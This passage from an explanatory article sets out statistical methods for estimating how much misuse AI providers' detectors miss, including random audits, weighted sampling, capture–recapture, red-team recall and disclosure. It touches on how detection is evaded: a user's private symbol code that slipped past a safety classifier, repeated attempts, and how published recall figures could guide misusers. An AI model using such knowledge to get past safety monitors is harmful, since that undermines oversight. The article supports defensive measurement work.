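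Evidence of this misuse has to come from outside the AI industry. Governments, United Nations panels and independent investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Suppliers might notice a biological weapons project earlier, because making a virus still requires materials and equipment even with AI, as War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues. Checking laboratory orders could reveal a dangerous project whatever model its designers used, but it would also expose the unpublished work of legitimate laboratories. A suspicious order wouldn't show whether an AI system was involved, so an AI provider might still not learn that its detectors had missed anything.

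## How can missed misuse be counted?

A provider can't list the misuse it has missed, but it can sometimes estimate how much there is. Reviewers can count the flagged cases by reading the alerts. To calculate recall, the share of misuse that the detectors flag, they also need the number of missed cases (false negatives), which are mixed in, unread, with millions of harmless conversations.

### Why reviewed cases give too high a figure

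In the invented service from earlier, 100 conversations a day are misuse and the detector flags 80 of them. Suppose reviewers read every alert and find five of the 20 misses through complaints from victims. They have confirmed 85 cases, 80 of which the detector caught, so its recall appears to be 94% when it is really 80%.

Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to have the result checked. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal cancer scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

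A better estimate comes from assuming that patients who didn't have a biopsy had cancer as often as those with the same scan result who did. That gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan detected only about 57% of cancers. But this estimate depends heavily on the five cancers found among the 40 patients who had a biopsy after a normal scan. If there had been three, the estimate would be 69%. It would also be wrong if those 40 patients had a biopsy because they had other symptoms.

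The bias is common even among specialists. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Social media companies have published a figure with a similar weakness. When Facebook began publishing figures on hate speech, its systems had found 23.6% of the removed posts before any user reported them. By 2021 the share was over 97%. Facebook (2021) warned that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", because it leaves out posts that neither the systems nor the users caught.

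### What a random sample can rule out

To avoid this bias, reviewers can read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If a share p of all unflagged conversations is misuse, the chance that a sample of n includes none is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the rule of three used in the earlier test for false positives. If reviewers read 3,000 conversations and find no misuse, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of unflagged conversations are misuse.

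An upper limit of 0.1% on the misuse rate still allows 10,000 cases in 10 million conversations. If the detectors caught 80 cases in the same traffic, their recall could be anywhere from 0.8% to 100%. To bring the limit down to 100 cases, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding any misuse, which would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each.

A sample with no missed items can mislead. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which deals with document searches, points out that such a sample always gives an estimated recall of exactly 100%. The upper limit on the number of misses is therefore more informative than the estimate.

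In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) applied the rule of three to real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. They looked for conversations about suicide or self-harm in which Ash gave the user no crisis resources. These failures are not misuse, but they can be counted the same way. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found six that involved a risk of suicide or self-harm. Ash had given crisis resources in all six, so the upper limit on failures was 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations.

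Only 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so even failures at that low limit would affect half of the risky conversations. A perfect score on the six cases alone is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

When a sample does contain misses, the total can still be very uncertain. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labelled conversations and a second program flagged likely errors. Reviewers then read 5,000 of the 122,883 conversations that the second program had not flagged. They found 11 errors, four of them toxic conversations labelled harmless. Because reviewers read about one in 25 of these conversations, four misses suggest about 100 in total, but with so few cases the 95% range runs from about 30 to 260.

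Using a model to read the sample is cheaper, but when misuse is rare, its false positives can outnumber the real cases. The Ash study also tested a language model as judge on the 600 conversations. It found all six real cases and wrongly flagged five of the 594 others, or 0.84%. If one conversation in 1,000 were misuse, the same error rate would produce about eight false cases for every real one.

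A standard correction subtracts the expected errors:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f),

where r is the share of real cases that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. In this example the measured rate would be 0.94%, and the correction would bring it back to 0.1%. But the 95% range for f, based on those 594 conversations, is about 0.3% to 1.9%. With the lower value, the corrected rate would be 0.64%, and with the higher one it would be negative. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, avoids the problem by applying the correction only to a preselected group in which 78% of the cases are real. For misuse, people could instead read everything the judge flags in the sample.

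### Sampling suspicious traffic more heavily

Reviewers can find more misuse for the same effort by reading a larger share of the conversations that look suspicious. For example, if a risk score marks 100,000 of 10 million unflagged conversations as suspicious but below the alert threshold, reviewers can sample those at a higher rate than the rest. To correct for this oversampling when they estimate total misuse, they count each case they find as 1 divided by its chance of selection.

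| | Suspicious | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged conversations | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Conversations read | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Conversations that each one stands for | 50 | 9,900 |
| Misuse found | 6 | 0 |
| Estimated misuse | 300 | 0 |

The estimate is 300 missed cases. Someone who ignored the weighting would see six cases in 3,000 conversations and estimate 20,000.

The estimate is weak for the second column, where up to 29,700 cases could remain by the rule of three. That is about three times the limit from 3,000 purely random conversations. If the reviewers had found one case there, the estimate would have risen to 10,200. Weighted sampling therefore works well for misuse that the risk score partly detects, but it can weaken the search for unfamiliar misuse.

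*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. The system measures prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. An item is more likely to be sampled if it has more views or a higher risk score, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. Compared with sampling by views alone, the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

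A language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 sampled items a day for each policy area, and people check some of its labels. The system can detect a week-to-week change of about 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's prevalence. Prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so user reports alone would have been a poor measure of it.

Weighting doesn't always save this much. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) reports that, in simulations on public comments, grouping comments by risk score cut the reading by at most half. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a more than sixfold gain in efficiency in one test where errors were extremely rare. Sampling in proportion to the score, without such groups, was less stable because a few items received extreme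 weights.

### Published figures from platforms and AI companies

Wei and colleagues knew of only three platforms that published prevalence: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. Meta, which owns Facebook, samples views of posts and has staff label each post. For some types of violation it samples suspicious views more heavily.

A provider can calculate recall from prevalence if it also knows how many violations it caught. Wei and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed about 33,000 toxic comments, and 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic, so its recall was 33%. Its accuracy, the share of all comments it judged correctly, was nearly 95% because most comments were harmless and it left them alone.

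Measuring a rate to within 20%, the precision they aimed for, requires a random sample containing nearly 100 violations. If 4.1% of comments are violations, that means reading about 2,200 comments. If one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, it means reading about 9.6 million conversations. Random sampling therefore suits frequent violations, such as hate speech, much better than rare ones, such as help with a biological weapon.

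Outsiders have made one such estimate for an AI model. The New York Times (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok, xAI's chatbot, made over 11 days, and found 101 sexualised images of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the total number of images as 4.6 million, so each sampled image represents 230, for an estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

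The group also estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in all. Another estimate, which covered only images of women over nine days, was at least 1.8 million. Outsiders could count these images because Grok posted them publicly on X, but they have no access to private conversations.

AI companies' own figures mostly measure something narrower than total missed misuse. OpenAI measured recall on a test set, and Anthropic compared its classifiers with a concern score within groups of similar conversations. It is unclear whether any AI company has published an estimate of how much misuse gets past its detectors in all live traffic. Slingshot AI's figure for Ash is a comparable estimate, but it concerns users at risk, not misuse.

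### Estimating the total from two detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then checking how many of a second catch carry the mark. This method, known as capture–recapture, can also use the overlap between two detectors. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 cases flagged by detector A and 50 flagged by detector B, with 20 cases flagged by both. B caught a third of A's cases. If it also caught a third of all cases, the total is

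60 × 50 / 20 = 150.

Together the detectors found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 cases, which leaves an estimated 60 that neither flagged.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to flag a case that A flagged than any other case. In practice, some misuse is easier for every detector to catch. Suppose the true total is 200 cases, half of them crude and half disguised.

| | Crude | Disguised | Total |
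|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Caught by A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Caught by B | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Caught by both | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Estimate | 100 | 100 | 143 |

The overall estimate, 60 × 50 / 21, is 57 cases too low, although the detectors' errors are unrelated within each type. Estimating the two types separately would give the correct total, but someone would have to know which difference between cases matters. The estimate for disguised cases also depends on a single shared case. With two shared cases it would fall from 100 to 50, and with none the formula would divide by zero.

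Cases that neither detector can catch don't affect the calculation. If 500 people began a new kind of fraud that neither detector recognised, the estimate would still be 143. But the estimate would be far too high if A worked mainly on English text and B on Spanish, because the two detectors would share few cases.

Published uses of capture–recapture in computer security or content moderation are hard to find. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Meta researchers Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) considered using it to count posts that a platform had wrongly removed. They rejected it because users are more likely to appeal obvious mistakes, and auditors are also more likely to catch them. They call the estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness". That seems too harsh for a provider that wants only a rough minimum, because if two detectors tend to catch the same cases and share a good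 number of them, the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

### What confirmed misses can prove

Agarwal and colleagues prefer a limit that doesn't depend on how the misses came to light. If detectors correctly caught T cases and other sources revealed C confirmed misses, then

recall ≤ T / (T + C).

In an invented example, a platform removes a million posts and confirms 140,000 misses through user reports. Even if every removal was correct, recall is at most 87.7%. If a tenth of the confirmed reports were mistaken, the limit would be 88.8%. More confirmed reports could only lower the limit, so it holds even if few people report misuse. But the count of caught misuse, T, must include everything the platform caught by any method, or the limit will be too low.

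The Ash study illustrates the calculation with real data. The Ash chatbot has a separate safety classifier. In a sample of 20,000 conversations, the language model judge flagged 800 as possible cases of suicide or self-harm risk. The classifier had caught 456 of these, and clinicians confirmed 80 real cases among the other 344. Within the flagged group, the classifier's recall was therefore at most 456 / 536, or 85%. The chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier missed.

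This method would probably be less useful to an AI provider than to a social media company. People who see a hateful post can report it, but the only person who sees a misuse conversation is usually the one responsible. A fraud victim may not know that a model wrote the letter they received. With few confirmed misses, the limit stays close to 100%, so it rules out very little.

### What red-team recall measures

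Red-team testers know every attack they sent, so they can calculate recall without searching for misses. If a detector flags 190 of 200 attacks, its recall on those attacks is 95%.

Live misuse may be a different mix. Suppose 60% of it resembles the testers' attacks, and the detector catches only 10% of the rest. Its recall on live misuse is then

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10% = 61%.

A gap of this size is plausible, since the detector Qwen3Guard-8B did far worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. Recall measured by red-teaming can also understate recall on real misuse, because testers often choose harder cases than most misusers would attempt.

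A detector's miss rate usually describes single attempts, but a determined person can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of avoiding detection and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 avoids detection is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. In practice, alerts from earlier attempts might get the person banned first.

Tamkin and colleagues write that pre-release tests can cover only "issues we think to look for". Testers would be unlikely to invent the private code that one Ash user described, in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier did not fire.

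A provider can make its tests more realistic by using misuse it discovered after last updating the detector. Real people produced those cases, and the detector can't have learned from them.

### What a provider could publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. The official reporting template includes precision (the share of removals that were correct), recall, and an explanation of the method. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define accuracy. A platform could use the share of its decisions that weren't overturned on appeal, which is very easy to calculate but leaves out any violations the platform missed.

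For each broad type of misuse, an AI provider could publish:

- the share of its traffic that the figures cover, since it can't audit past conversations under zero-retention agreements;
- how many unflagged conversations it sampled, how it chose them, how many were misuse, and the range this implies for the total;
- the error rate of the people or models that labelled the sample;
- the number of confirmed cases that raised no alert and came to light through complaints, tips or investigations;
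- recall in red-team tests, with the date and what the testers knew about the detectors.

The provider should also state the lowest rate of misuse that its audit could have detected. Agarwal and colleagues recommend labelling a check as uninformative if it could not have found a problem. They want the provider to set that threshold before it looks at the data.

Outsiders would need some assurance that the numbers are sound. Meta (2022) describes an assessment of its controls over prevalence data, from collection to reporting. Outside reviewers suggested that Facebook break prevalence down by region, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Figures by language would be similarly useful for an AI provider, because a good average could hide poor detection in languages other than English.

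The main argument against publishing is that it could help misusers. If a provider reports 90% recall for malware and 30% for fraud, fraudsters learn that they have a good chance of getting through. This argument is strong for current figures on specific techniques, much weaker for last year's recall on a broad type of misuse, and weaker still for sample size or sampling method. Dobi and colleagues omit Pinterest's actual prevalence for sensitive policies because it is confidential.

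Publication could also penalise careful companies. A provider that audits 300,000 conversations will probably find more misses than one that audits 3,000, and journalists might compare only the counts. A company could improve its figures by narrowing its definition of misuse or confirming fewer complaints. If it had to announce a recall target in advance, it might choose an easy one. Fixed definitions and an outside auditor would make the figures harder to manipulate but add to the cost.

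Audits also intrude on the privacy of harmless users. A model can do most of the reading, but it will make the labelling errors described above. For the rarest and most dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons, even a large audit would usually find nothing, and readers might take that as proof of safety. Confirmed misses and red-team results would be more useful for this kind of misuse, although detailed results would be the most dangerous to publish.
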